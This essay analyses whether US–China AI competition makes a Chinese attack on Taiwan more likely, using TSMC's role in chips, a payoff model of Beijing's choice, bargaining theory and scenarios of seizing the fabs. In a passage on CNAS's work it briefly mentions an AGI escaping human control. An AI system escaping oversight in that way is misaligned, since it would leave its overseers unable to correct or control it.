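# Whether US–China AI competition raises or lowers the risk of war over Taiwan

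## Taiwan, AI chips and the rivalry between Washington and Beijing

Taiwan is a self-governing island of about 23 million people off the southeastern coast of China. The People's Republic of China claims it as Chinese territory but has never ruled it. The United States sells Taiwan weapons and leaves open whether American forces would defend it. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), based on the island, makes most of the world's advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China are competing to lead in AI. Some analysts think this competition gives Beijing new reasons to attack Taiwan, some think it gives both Beijing and Washington new reasons for restraint, and others think it has little effect on the risk of war because the quarrel over Taiwan is much older than AI.

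### Chips, fabs and compute

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. Today's leading AI models are neural networks. Training one means adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model performs well, and both training and running it consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. A GPU splits that work into thousands of pieces and handles them in parallel. In AI, "compute" means the processing power available to a developer, which in practice is its stock of these chips.

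Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) explain in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that compute is one of three basic inputs to an AI model, along with data and algorithms. China has plenty of data and nearly half of the world's top AI researchers, but it lacks advanced chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on far fewer GPUs than leading competitors used, yet the model performed on a par with theirs, which shows that clever engineering can replace some hardware. Even so, DeepSeek's chief executive named the shortage of advanced chips as the company's most significant challenge, and DeepSeek later delayed a model because it did not have enough compute.

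A fab is a factory where machines make chips by printing circuit patterns, layer by layer, onto discs of silicon. Different companies usually design and make a chip. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the best-known AI chips, owns no fabs and sends its designs to TSMC. Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987 to make only chips that other companies had designed, which let it pool orders from much of the industry. More orders help a manufacturer cover the cost of a leading-edge fab, which is tens of billions of dollars, and making more chips teaches it how to reduce defects. A company with more orders therefore tends to increase its lead.

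According to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, by August 2025 TSMC was the only company producing chips at the scale and precision that frontier AI (the most capable models at any given time) requires, and virtually all of those chips came from Taiwan. TSMC had begun making some advanced chips at a plant in Arizona that year, but they still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory.

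The dependence also extends well beyond TSMC. Nvidia's next-generation system, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan, according to *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, an article that Sherry Hsiao wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026. Companies that want an alternative to Nvidia still depend on Taiwan. AMD's competing Helios system also uses Taiwanese suppliers, and OpenAI turned to TSMC to make Jalapeño, its first in-house chip.

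China has much less access to the same chips because American export controls limit what its companies may buy. The Institute for the Study of War, a research organisation in Washington, reported that, as of August 2026, Chinese firms could buy Nvidia's H200 but not the much more powerful B300.

### The claim to Taiwan and the American response

Beijing's claim to Taiwan comes out of the Chinese Civil War. In 1949 the Communists defeated Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government, which fled to Taiwan and moved its capital there. For decades, Chiang and his party went on claiming to be the legitimate government of all China (Chew, 2026, *Trump and Xi didn't 'talk much' about Taiwan*). Taiwan's official name is still the Republic of China. The island has since become a democracy, and its foreign ministry holds that only the people of Taiwan can decide its future.

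The Communist Party presents unification as part of "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", which it aims to complete by 2049. It also classes Taiwan as a "core interest", a term for matters on which it will not negotiate, according to the US Department of War's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, has tied his legacy to the issue. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is almost four decades older than the chipmaker TSMC, so the island's chip factories cannot be the reason Beijing wants it. At most they can affect when and how Beijing acts, and what it stands to lose by acting.

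China says its policy is peaceful unification, but it has never renounced force. The US Department of War noticed that Chinese officials had repeatedly left the word "peaceful" out of prominent statements in 2024 and 2025, and read this as part of a campaign to compel unification through pressure. The evidence is mixed, since China's Taiwan Affairs Office later reaffirmed peaceful unification as the basic policy.

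Under its traditional policy of strategic ambiguity, the United States does not say whether it would go to war for Taiwan. The policy is meant to restrain both sides. Beijing must consider that the United States might intervene, while Taipei cannot count on it and so has reason not to provoke a war by declaring formal independence. The United States does not recognise Taiwan as an independent state, but it has long supported the status quo and supplied the island with arms.

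Ambiguity of this kind works only if the uncertainty is deliberate and both sides understand its limits. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) argues that it has become "unstrategic" under President Donald Trump, and that a series of summits and visits has raised doubts about whether American policy will hold. One source of doubt is a proposed $14 billion sale of missiles, air defences and anti-drone weapons to Taiwan. Congress approved the package in January 2026, but the White House was still holding it back in November, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026), and Trump has said it could be a "negotiating chip" with Beijing.

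### The 2027 goal and the forms an attack could take

The year 2027 comes up often in discussions of Taiwan. In February 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi had instructed the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, the centenary of the PLA's founding. The Department of War similarly says that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over the island by the end of that year.

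In March 2026 the US intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders did not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Intelligence*, a report for the Arms Control Association, that this contradicts the widespread interpretation of Burns's remark as evidence of a plan to invade. It is consistent with the remark itself, which was about being ready to invade. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate that China was building the ability to seize Taiwan by force if necessary, but probably preferred to create the conditions for an eventual peaceful unification (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026).

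The reasons for that preference are partly military. The agencies found that Chinese officials regard an amphibious invasion as extremely difficult, with a serious risk of failure. The Taipei Times (2025) reported a Pentagon finding that Beijing's leaders remained uncertain whether the PLA could take the island while also holding off American forces. These are outside judgements about a secretive leadership's intentions in early 2026, and they could go out of date quickly.

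An attack could take several forms, and the Department of War names three that the PLA is refining:

- In an invasion, Chinese troops would cross the Taiwan Strait, land on the island and occupy it.
- In a strike campaign, missiles and aircraft would hit targets on Taiwan to force its government to give in, without a landing.
- In a blockade, Chinese ships and aircraft would cut off the island's trade, including its fuel, until Taipei accepted Beijing's terms.

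The PLA rehearsed elements of all of these in 2024, with exercises that included strikes on sea and land targets and blocking access to key ports. China also applies pressure short of war. The Institute for the Study of War reports that the Chinese coast guard has kept up permanent patrols in waters up to 200 nautical miles east of Taiwan since June 2026. Such patrols make it harder to tell when a blockade has begun.

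### The AI contest and the summits of 2026

The United States is usually estimated to be months ahead of China in AI. In a Council on Foreign Relations article, Hsiao describes this as the general view in September 2026, but cautions that the true gap is hard to assess and adds that Chinese developers seemed to have narrowed it since May. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that unsettled both Washington and Wall Street. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick had estimated a year earlier that China was only a few months behind, so on these rough measures neither country has pulled far ahead.

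A lead of months would matter little in most industries, but it looks more important to people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, and who believe that whoever builds it first will gain a lasting advantage. Many American policymakers think AGI could arrive within a few years. It is much less clear whether Xi and his colleagues think so.

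Xi and Trump met three times in 2026, and Xi raised Taiwan each time. He gave his bluntest warning in Beijing on 14 May. According to the readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he told Trump that Taiwan was the most important issue between the two countries and that they would have "clashes and even conflicts" if they handled it badly. The White House account of the meeting did not mention Taiwan. Trump moved on to the next topic without responding, according to an anonymous White House official cited in the Washington Examiner's *Xi warns Trump of 'clashes' and 'conflicts' over Taiwan*.

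Xi made a more specific request at the White House on 24 September, when, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he urged the United States to "adhere to the correct position of opposing 'Taiwan independence'". The established American wording is that the United States "does not support" independence, whereas "oppose" would suggest that Washington was actively working against it. Jennifer Welch, a former China and Taiwan director on the US National Security Council, told Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call*, that China would use such a change to weaken Taiwan's confidence in American support. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had not talked about Taiwan very much. Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported that the White House fact sheet on the visit again did not mention the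 island.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi told Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations, and Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwan independence. Xinhua, China's state news agency, would have had every reason to publicise a concession, so its report of the old wording suggests that Xi had not obtained the new one. The mood was friendly, but analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought new American curbs on AI chips were already straining the truce between the two countries.

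In the Chinese accounts of all three meetings, Xi's remarks on Taiwan concern independence, territory and the stability of relations. He does not connect Taiwan with chips or AI, even at the September and November meetings, where he discussed AI separately. This fits the view that Beijing's motives are political, but it is weak evidence, because a leader who wanted control of the fabs, or feared the advantage they gave his rival, would be unlikely to say so to the American president.

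### The baseline risk

The baseline risk, used to judge the effect of AI competition, is the risk of war over Taiwan that would exist without that competition. "War" here means China's use of armed force against Taiwan, by invasion, strikes or an enforced blockade, whether or not the United States joins in.

There would be a risk of war over Taiwan even without AI competition. It comes from the Communist Party's commitment to unification, the growth of the PLA, a Taiwanese public that increasingly rejects unification, and doubts about what Washington would do. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick mention a fragile Chinese economy, corruption scandals in the PLA and its limited combat experience as restraints on Beijing. Taiwan's chip industry would also have some of its effect without AI competition, because phones, cars and weapons would still need Taiwanese chips and a war would still be ruinously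 expensive for the world economy.

Nobody can observe this baseline directly, because the AI competition is already under way. The next Communist Party congress is in late 2027, and Taiwan and the United States both hold presidential elections in 2028. Some AI developers also expect AGI in those years, so if China attacked in 2028, the date alone would not be enough to tell whether AI had contributed. The arguments therefore have to be judged by their mechanisms, which means asking what AI competition changes, for whom, and whether that change would be large enough to affect a decision about war.

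Nearly all analysts, including those most worried about AI, think Beijing's motives are mainly political. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick stress this, but argue that fear of falling irrevocably behind in AI could add to the pressure to attack. Hsiao, in the Council on Foreign Relations article, thinks the AI race has changed Taiwan's importance for Washington more than for Beijing, and wants the United States to use its dependence on the island to make the case for stability. They disagree about what AI adds to the existing danger, so the question is whether US–China competition over AI makes war over Taiwan more or less likely than it would otherwise be, and by how much.

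## How AI competition could enter Beijing's decision

Competition over AI could change what Beijing hopes to gain by attacking Taiwan, what it expects to pay, or what it thinks will happen if it holds off. These effects can pull in opposite directions, so it helps to put them into one simple model. Beijing attacks if

pU + pS + D − K − L > W

The left side is what Beijing expects from attacking now, and the right side is what it expects from waiting.

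- **p** is the chance that the attack succeeds, from 0 to 1.
- **U** is the political value to Beijing of taking Taiwan.
- **S** is the value of the fabs it would seize.
- **D** is the value of denying Taiwan's chips to the United States.
- **K** is the cost of the war in lives, money and political risk.
- **L** is the lost-access cost, meaning what China loses when it can no longer get chips from Taiwan.
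- **W** is the value of waiting, including the chance of getting Taiwan peacefully or attacking at a better moment.

Beijing gets U and S only if it wins, so p multiplies both. It could get D even from a failed invasion, because the fighting might halt production at the fabs. It incurs K and L whether it wins or loses. If it captured working fabs, it would recover some of L, and S includes that recovery.

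W needs some care. Expecting American AI to leave China far behind gives Chinese leaders a reason to attack Taiwan only if the attack would slow American AI or secure something China could not get later. Otherwise, China would suffer the same loss whether or not it attacked. The benefit of slowing American AI can be counted as a higher D or a lower W, but counting it in both would exaggerate the motive.

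### A worked example

The numbers here are purely illustrative. They set U at 100 and measure everything else against it.

The first case assumes that an attack has even odds of success (p = 0.5) and that Beijing sees no military or commercial prize in the fabs (S = D = 0). War lowers Beijing's payoff by 70, losing access to Taiwanese chips lowers it by another 20, and waiting is worth 0. Attacking is then worth 50 − 70 − 20 = −40, so Beijing waits.

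Suppose AI makes the chips matter more. Denying them to the United States adds 10 to the score for attacking, and losing China's own supply subtracts only 5, because China already gets few of the best chips. The score rises to 50 + 10 − 70 − 5 = −15, and Beijing still waits. But if Beijing also comes to expect that waiting will leave it worse off, at −20, it attacks, even though the score for attacking is still −15.

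| Case | Attack now | Wait | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips matter little | −40 | 0 | Wait |
| Chips matter more | −15 | 0 | Wait |
| Chips matter more and the future looks worse | −15 | −20 | Attack |
| Only the future looks worse | −40 | −20 | Wait |

The last row shows that moderate pessimism would not be enough by itself, because W would have to fall below −40. W could still fall that far much more easily than the chip terms could close the same gap. L cannot go below zero, so removing it completely adds only 20. At even odds, the fabs would have to be worth more than 80 to tip the decision alone, which is nearly as much as Taiwan's whole political value. A leader who thought a rival was about to gain permanent dominance could put W at −100. D could also become very large for such a leader, but because of the same belief. A belief about the future can therefore decide the matter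 alone, which small changes in the value of chips will rarely do.

### What an attack would cost China

K is the largest of the costs. *If China Attacks Taiwan* (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a study for the German Marshall Fund, a policy organisation in Washington, estimates its size from two hypothetical conflicts set between 2026 and 2030.

In the minor-conflict scenario, China tries to close Taiwan's main ports for several weeks. Dozens of Chinese and Taiwanese personnel die, and American warships escort merchant vessels through. China's military capacity is almost unaffected. Its economy suffers more, as investors pull money out and foreign companies speed up plans to manufacture elsewhere.

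In the major war scenario, China invades and fails after several months. It loses roughly 100,000 personnel, and the United States loses about 5,000. China also loses so many ships and transport aircraft that it cannot attempt another landing for two or three years. The defeat is too big to hide, and the army might back a rival leader or attempt a coup.

Greitens and colleagues cite estimates that even a limited escalation would cost the world economy at least $2–3 trillion, and a war around $10 trillion. Only part of those losses would fall on China, but China is badly exposed. Exports make up 20% of its economic output and support about 13% of its jobs, and it holds $3.1 trillion in assets abroad. It has also relied more on foreign customers for growth since its property market collapsed.

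It is less clear how much these costs would deter Beijing. Greitens and colleagues think the costs would matter a lot in a minor conflict, where Beijing wants to send a political signal and keep its export markets. They would matter less in a full invasion, which Beijing would start only after deciding that the economy came second. Xi might also underestimate the costs, or think that doing nothing would be worse for him.

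The study's major war is a defeat, and a victory would presumably bring smaller losses. K is then the average of the two losses, weighted by p. If the losses were 40 in victory and 100 in defeat, even odds would give the 70 in the worked example. If Beijing became convinced that Washington would stay out and raised its estimate of p to 0.8, K would fall to 52 and the score would be 80 − 52 − 20 = 8. Beijing would then attack even with S, D and W all at zero. This is why the study treats expected American intervention as the key to Beijing's calculations. If AI changes how willing the United States is to fight, that could easily matter more than the value of the fabs.

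### Why rational states fight

A score above W still does not fully explain war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) starts from the fact that war is costly, so both sides would be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement the fighting would eventually produce.

Fearon illustrates this with two players dividing $100. Either can choose to fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each player, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than that, from $31–$69 to $69–$31. More generally, if one side would win with probability p, and fighting costs that side a and the other side b, both prefer peace whenever the first side's share lies between p − a and p + b.

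By the same logic, if Beijing were about to attack, Taipei and Washington would have reason to offer something that made waiting more attractive, which would raise W. So an argument that AI makes war more likely has to explain both why Beijing would want to attack and why the parties could not reach a deal. Fearon considers three possible obstacles to a deal: private information, commitment problems and indivisible stakes.

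### Private information

Leaders know things about their own forces and resolve that their rivals do not. They also have reasons to mislead. They may exaggerate their strength to get better terms, or hide it to preserve surprise.

In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan and refused to make serious concessions. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved, but it could not use this knowledge in the negotiations. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had just told them, and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined it.

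AI adds to what rivals can hide. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, writes in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that governments can make informed estimates of a rival's computing power but find it hard to verify how the rival uses it. Algorithms also matter, and outsiders cannot see them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about how it affects the balance of power and both think they would win.

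More openness might help, though the LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that learning what a rival has built could also make a country more afraid. Over Taiwan, the most important private information is probably still whether the United States would fight, which the US policy of strategic ambiguity concealed long before anyone worried about AI.

### Commitment problems

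Two states that agree about which is stronger can still go to war if one cannot be trusted to keep a bargain once its position improves. This is the obstacle to a peaceful settlement that matters most for arguments about AGI.

Fearon imagines a rising state and a declining one that bargain over the same dispute year after year. The rising state would win a war this year with probability p₁, and from next year with a higher probability, p₂. Once it is stronger it will demand more, and the declining state will have to accept. The most it can offer now is everything in dispute for this one year. If even that does not make up for the worse years to come, the declining state attacks while it still has a good chance. It does so when

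δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much it values next year compared with this one.

Suppose that getting everything for a year is worth 1, δ is 0.9, c is 1 and p₁ is 0.5. War is then worth 4 to the declining state. If the rival's chances will rise only to 0.55, the best peaceful offer is worth 4.15, and the two can stay at peace. If they will rise to 0.8, the best offer is worth only 1.9, so the declining state attacks because peace is worth less to it than war, even if it doesn't expect the rival to invade later.

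In the AI version, the United States is the rising state. Washington might sincerely promise never to use advanced AI to threaten China's survival, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why Beijing would struggle to believe it. The penalties for breaking the promise, such as a damaged reputation or lost money, might look trivial to a country that AI had made overwhelmingly powerful. Intentions also change, because a president who means the promise may leave office, or may want more once dominance is within reach.

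This argument assumes that AGI would shift power by a very large amount, which Fearon himself doubts. In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, he argues that AGI is unlikely to remove the ability of nuclear-armed states to destroy each other's cities. A state with swarms of AI-controlled drones would still find it dangerous to invade a nuclear power and hard to force it to give up a vital interest. If he is right, p₂ is not much higher than p₁ where China's survival is concerned. His argument is less reassuring about Taiwan, because AI might change the outcome of a fight over the island without making either country's nuclear weapons useless.

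Beijing might also fear a decisive American advantage even if such an advantage is impossible. Patell and Guest stress that the fear alone could raise the risk of war, but they also think uncertainty makes reassurance easier. Chinese leaders may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get it, or that it would use it to destroy them. They may also expect to catch up. Any of these beliefs makes risking war harder to justify. Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction.

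Fear of American AI gives Beijing a reason to attack Taiwan only if Beijing thinks that losing the island's chips would hold the United States back for long enough to matter. Even then, cyberattacks or sabotage might look like less risky ways to stop American AI than a war.

### Indivisible stakes

One explanation for war is that the thing in dispute seems impossible to share. Fearon finds this the least convincing explanation, because states can usually add money to a deal, link the dispute to other issues or take turns. Chips are easy to divide, because the United States can vary how many it sells to China and how good they are, as it already does through export controls.

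Control of the fabs is harder to divide, and it raises the problem of trust again. Fearon notes that a concession of strategic territory can make the other side stronger in the next negotiation. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. Washington could have the same worry about letting Beijing influence TSMC. But this worry leads to war only if even the smallest possible concession would shift power a great deal, and governments can adjust chip sales in small steps.

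Sovereignty over Taiwan looks much less divisible, mainly because politics in both Beijing and Taipei rules out most compromises. That problem is part of U and would exist without AI. The gains from AGI could be divided even if they all went to the first country to build it, because that country could share them. The difficulty would again be whether anyone believed its promise to do so.

The main arguments about AI and Taiwan fit into the model as follows.

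| Argument | Terms affected | What could block a deal |
|---|---|---|
| China wants to use the fabs | S | Commitment: control of the fabs would strengthen China in later bargaining |
| China wants to stop the United States from using them | D | Commitment: Washington cannot guarantee how it will use its AI |
| Export controls cut China off from chips | L falls; S and D may rise | Commitment: Washington could reopen sales and then stop them again |
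| China learns to make its own chips | L falls; W may rise | Nothing new: this changes the price of war, not the chance of a deal |
| AGI creates a closing window | W falls | Commitment: a much stronger United States could break its promises |
| AI gives the United States more at stake in Taiwan | p falls; K rises | Private information: Beijing may not believe that Washington would fight |

### Preventive, pre-emptive and opportunistic war

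A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be in a worse position later, which the model represents as a fall in W. Levy's *Preventive War* distinguishes this from pre-emption, in which a state strikes first because it thinks an attack on it is imminent. A state starts an opportunistic war because p rises or K falls, perhaps while American forces are busy elsewhere, and it may do so even if it doesn't expect its position to worsen.

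People often confuse preventive and pre-emptive motives. The LessWrong essay describes a war to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence as "pre-emptive", but the rival is not about to attack, so the motive is preventive. The motive affects what would reduce the danger. Stronger defences on Taiwan discourage an opportunistic attack by lowering p, but a Beijing with a preventive motive might see them as a reason to attack before the defences are ready. Pre-emption would most likely matter after a crisis had begun, if China thought American forces were about to hit its missiles or ships.

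In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy argues that the preventive motive is stronger when a declining state expects the shift in power to be large, fast and permanent, and has a good chance of winning now. The motive is weaker when the state has other ways to recover. China can instead improve its own chips and AI, and its growing armed forces give it a military reason to wait. Levy emphasises that the motive depends on how leaders see these trends, so a mistaken belief in an American breakthrough could be as dangerous as a real one. However, Levy knows of no war that the preventive motive alone was enough to cause.

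### Limits of the model

Xi, his generals and other party leaders may have different goals and receive different information, but the model treats Beijing as a single decision-maker. Xi's interests could also differ from China's because of domestic politics. He might fight a war that was ruinous for the country because backing down would threaten his position, or avoid a war that China could win because he did not trust the army.

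It also leaves out accidents, such as Chinese and Taiwanese ships colliding and exchanging fire when neither government had chosen war. Greitens and colleagues see few realistic paths from an incident like that to a major war, because leaders would have chances to step back. But leaders need enough time and reliable information to do so, and Rendall and colleagues warn that military AI could leave them with less of both.

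Finally, the numbers stay fixed while Beijing decides. In a real rivalry, China might prepare for war because it feared the future, the United States might respond by arming Taiwan, and Beijing might take this as proof that its fear was justified. W could fall a little with every round. Fearon sees something similar in 1914, when fear of Russia's growing strength probably did not cause the war by itself but made Germany much more willing to risk one. Likewise, AI competition might not be enough to make Beijing plan an attack on Taiwan, but it could make Beijing less willing to back down in a crisis that had started over something else.

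## Taiwan's fabs as a prize to seize

The most direct way for AI to make war more likely would be to make Taiwan's fabs worth capturing. In the model of Beijing's decision, that would be a rise in S. The argument has four premises:

1. The first country to build AGI will gain a decisive and lasting advantage. This is the winner-take-all assumption.
2. The country with the most compute will be first.
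3. Whoever holds Taiwan will hold the most compute.
4. Captured fabs would work for Beijing soon enough to matter.

All four have to be at least roughly true. Idle fabs would be worth nothing to Beijing however important AI became, and working fabs would have only commercial value if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

### Who makes the argument

Most people who make this argument are American. Jeffrey Scott Shapiro, a former US official, wrote in The Washington Times (2026) that America's reliance on Taiwanese chips for AI is "a central reason" Xi wants the island. Shapiro infers this from the importance of the chips and cites no Chinese official or document. Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said that capturing the fabs would make China "like the new OPEC of silicon chips", according to Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan’s chip plants if China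 invades* (2023). *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (2026), an opinion article in The Wall Street Journal, makes a related claim about American interests, that a country determined to win the AI race cannot let its chief rival control the industrial base behind it.

At least one Chinese economist has said in a speech that "we must seize TSMC" (The Japan Times, 2022). Chen Wenling, chief economist at a research group under China's main economic planning agency, was describing what China should do if the West imposed sanctions as destructive as those on Russia. The speech was about supply chains and came months before the broad American chip controls of October 2022. It shows that the idea has circulated close to the Chinese government, but it is poor evidence of a plan to win an AI race.

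### The winner-take-all assumption

Senior figures in both US parties have talked as if the first country to build AGI would win. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick quote David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, as saying that neither country can risk the other gaining "a decisive advantage". The economic case for this view is that a country with better AI can use it more widely, learn from that use and spend the profits on more hardware, which improves its AI further. If AI also speeds up AI research, a lead in AI directly helps a country extend that lead.

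*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, modelled this feedback between a leader and a follower. The leader got a head start of 3 to 24 months, and the model then ran for 20 years. This was repeated 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The lead faded away in about 21% of the runs. In 28% it lasted but stayed modest, with the leader's income about 30% higher on average at the end. In the remaining 51%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's.

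That last figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that a technological lead increases its own rate of growth, which was true in 96% of the 100-fold cases. Sytsma drew the strength of this effect evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it should have been positive in about 2,500 runs. The 100-fold gap therefore appeared in roughly 78% of the runs with self-reinforcing progress and only about 5% of those without it. To set the upper limit, Sytsma assumed that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter for the overall quality of AI, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the extra speed as a lasting advantage. If rivals can copy more than this assumes, the lead is much less secure.

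Past leads did not last. An accompanying essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, cites Britain's monopoly on machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors, which imitation helped to erode. It also warns that two countries with similar AI models can still end up with very different economies.

Even a huge economic lead might not give the leader power over its rival. Sytsma does not claim that it would, and in the runs with self-reinforcing progress, the 100-fold gap took an average of about ten years to appear. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A government would have to apply AGI to particular tasks, and AGI would have to do them more cheaply or better than the alternatives. CNAS describes five ways AGI could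 shift power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects at home. Some of these could weaken the first country to build AGI, for example if the AGI escaped control or caused mass unemployment.

AI also has to be converted into military power. A commentary in The Cipher Brief suggests that the advantage may go to whichever country deploys AI fastest across its forces, even if another country has trained a better model.

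These objections are reasons to doubt an automatic and permanent victory, but one country could still gain a lead large enough to frighten the other. Even a modest chance of lasting inferiority could make advanced chips very valuable to Beijing.

### Compute and the lead in AI

Brookings, another Washington think tank, says the United States would hold the decisive advantage if the contest were only about compute and AGI. Pham and Scholten (2026) report in *The Chain of Peace* that the United States has 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China has about 15%, though they add that these figures are uncertain.

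The wide gap in chips has not produced an equally wide gap in AI models. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates a group of advanced economies, including the United States, as dominant over China in semiconductors and cloud computing but at parity with it in AI models. Brookings points out that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption and putting AI into physical machines than about a race to AGI.

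Parity in models could be misleading, however. American critics accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Copying can keep a country close behind the leader, but it does not help the country get ahead. And if two countries have equally good AI, the one with more chips can run more of it. Compute is a large advantage, though it does not determine who will be first.

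### What holding Taiwan would give Beijing

TSMC makes around 90% of the world's leading-edge chips, so Taiwan controls most of the future supply. If Beijing captured the fabs, it would control new production, but the United States would keep the chips already running in American data centres. China would need to run the fabs for some time before its own stock caught up.

Beijing would not get Nvidia's cooperation by seizing Taiwan, but Chinese firms such as Huawei design their own AI chips. If TSMC's fabs kept running, they could presumably make better versions of those chips than China's fabs can, so holding Taiwan could eventually bring Beijing a great deal of compute.

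### Whether captured fabs would work

The fabs would first have to survive the fighting. The National Interest's *In a Cross-Strait Scenario, Taiwan’s Semiconductors are Irrelevant* describes how easily a war could disrupt their operations. Missiles or sabotage could cut off their water, the PLA would attack power and transport, and Taiwan's own government might requisition TSMC's trucks. The United States might also destroy whatever was left. O'Brien told Semafor that America and its allies would never let the factories fall into Chinese hands, though he was no longer in office and was not announcing a policy.

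Undamaged fabs would still need foreign suppliers, which is Pham and Scholten's main argument. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and it relies on German light sources and optics. Most of the design software is American, and many of the specialised chemicals come from Japan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* adds that three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, make equipment with no substitute. If Washington stopped them from supplying and servicing that equipment, the captured fabs could not maintain their existing machines. ASML and TSMC have also reportedly developed a way to disable the most advanced machines remotely.

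Unlike an army that captures an oil field, an army that captures a fab has to persuade companies in several hostile countries to keep it running. If those companies refused, they would lose a major customer and their governments would face a longer chip shortage. But Beijing would need every essential supplier to cooperate, so a refusal by ASML alone could be enough to make the effort fail. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force", because an invasion would leave the factories unable to operate.

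China could try to replace the foreign machines, but Pham and Scholten cite assessments that it will not have a working EUV machine of its own before 2030, and one working machine is a long way from reliable mass production. If AGI arrives within a few years, as people who make the winner-take-all argument usually assume, fabs that stood idle until the 2030s would restart too late to help China build it first.

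The fabs also need their staff. Collins and Erickson (2023), in *Silicon Hegemon*, argue that it is much harder to force people to do a job well than to stop them from doing something. TSMC's engineers might refuse to work, quietly sabotage equipment or work less carefully than chipmaking requires. Many of the company's executives are American citizens or have children who are.

The politics of an occupation would make this worse. About a third of Taiwanese voters, some 6.5 million people, identify with the Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing regards as hostile. In *After the Invasion*, Blanchette and McGregor (2026) expect that even business leaders would have to show loyalty to the Communist Party or risk losing their jobs or going to prison. They describe a 2024 paper in which scholars at a think tank in Xiamen, China, admitted that opposition to unification had deepened and that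 many Chinese officials lacked a basic understanding of Taiwan. The paper soon disappeared from China's internet.

Conversely, Pham and Scholten argue that if TSMC could make leading-edge chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, the incentives "would actually favor a Chinese invasion", because China could seize the fabs and jump straight to the technological frontier. That goes too far, since the fighting could still wreck the fabs or drive away the engineers, and China's losses from the war would be just as large. But they are right that a more self-contained chip industry would make Taiwan a better prize. Chinese-made EUV machines would have a similar effect, although if China could build them, it would also need Taiwan's fabs less.

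### Taking TSMC without an invasion

Most of these obstacles would shrink if Beijing could gain control of TSMC without landing troops. Collins and Erickson imagine how it might try this in 2027.

In the scenario, the PLA begins live-fire exercises around Taiwan in May. Beijing orders aircraft bound for the island to land at Chinese airports first, and ships to stop for inspection. At the same time, Xi personally assures TSMC's suppliers and customers that their shipments are safe, and so are shipments of coal and gas for the power stations that serve the fabs. Insurers warn shipping companies to stay away. Food and fuel run low, unemployment rises, and the White House declines to send forces through the exercise zones.

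By August, TSMC's market value has fallen from $700 billion to $300 billion. China's state chip fund and SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, then offer to buy 51% of the company, which would cost about $153 billion at the reduced price. Beijing promises to protect traffic to and from the island if TSMC and Taipei accept. If they refuse, the exercises may go on for months.

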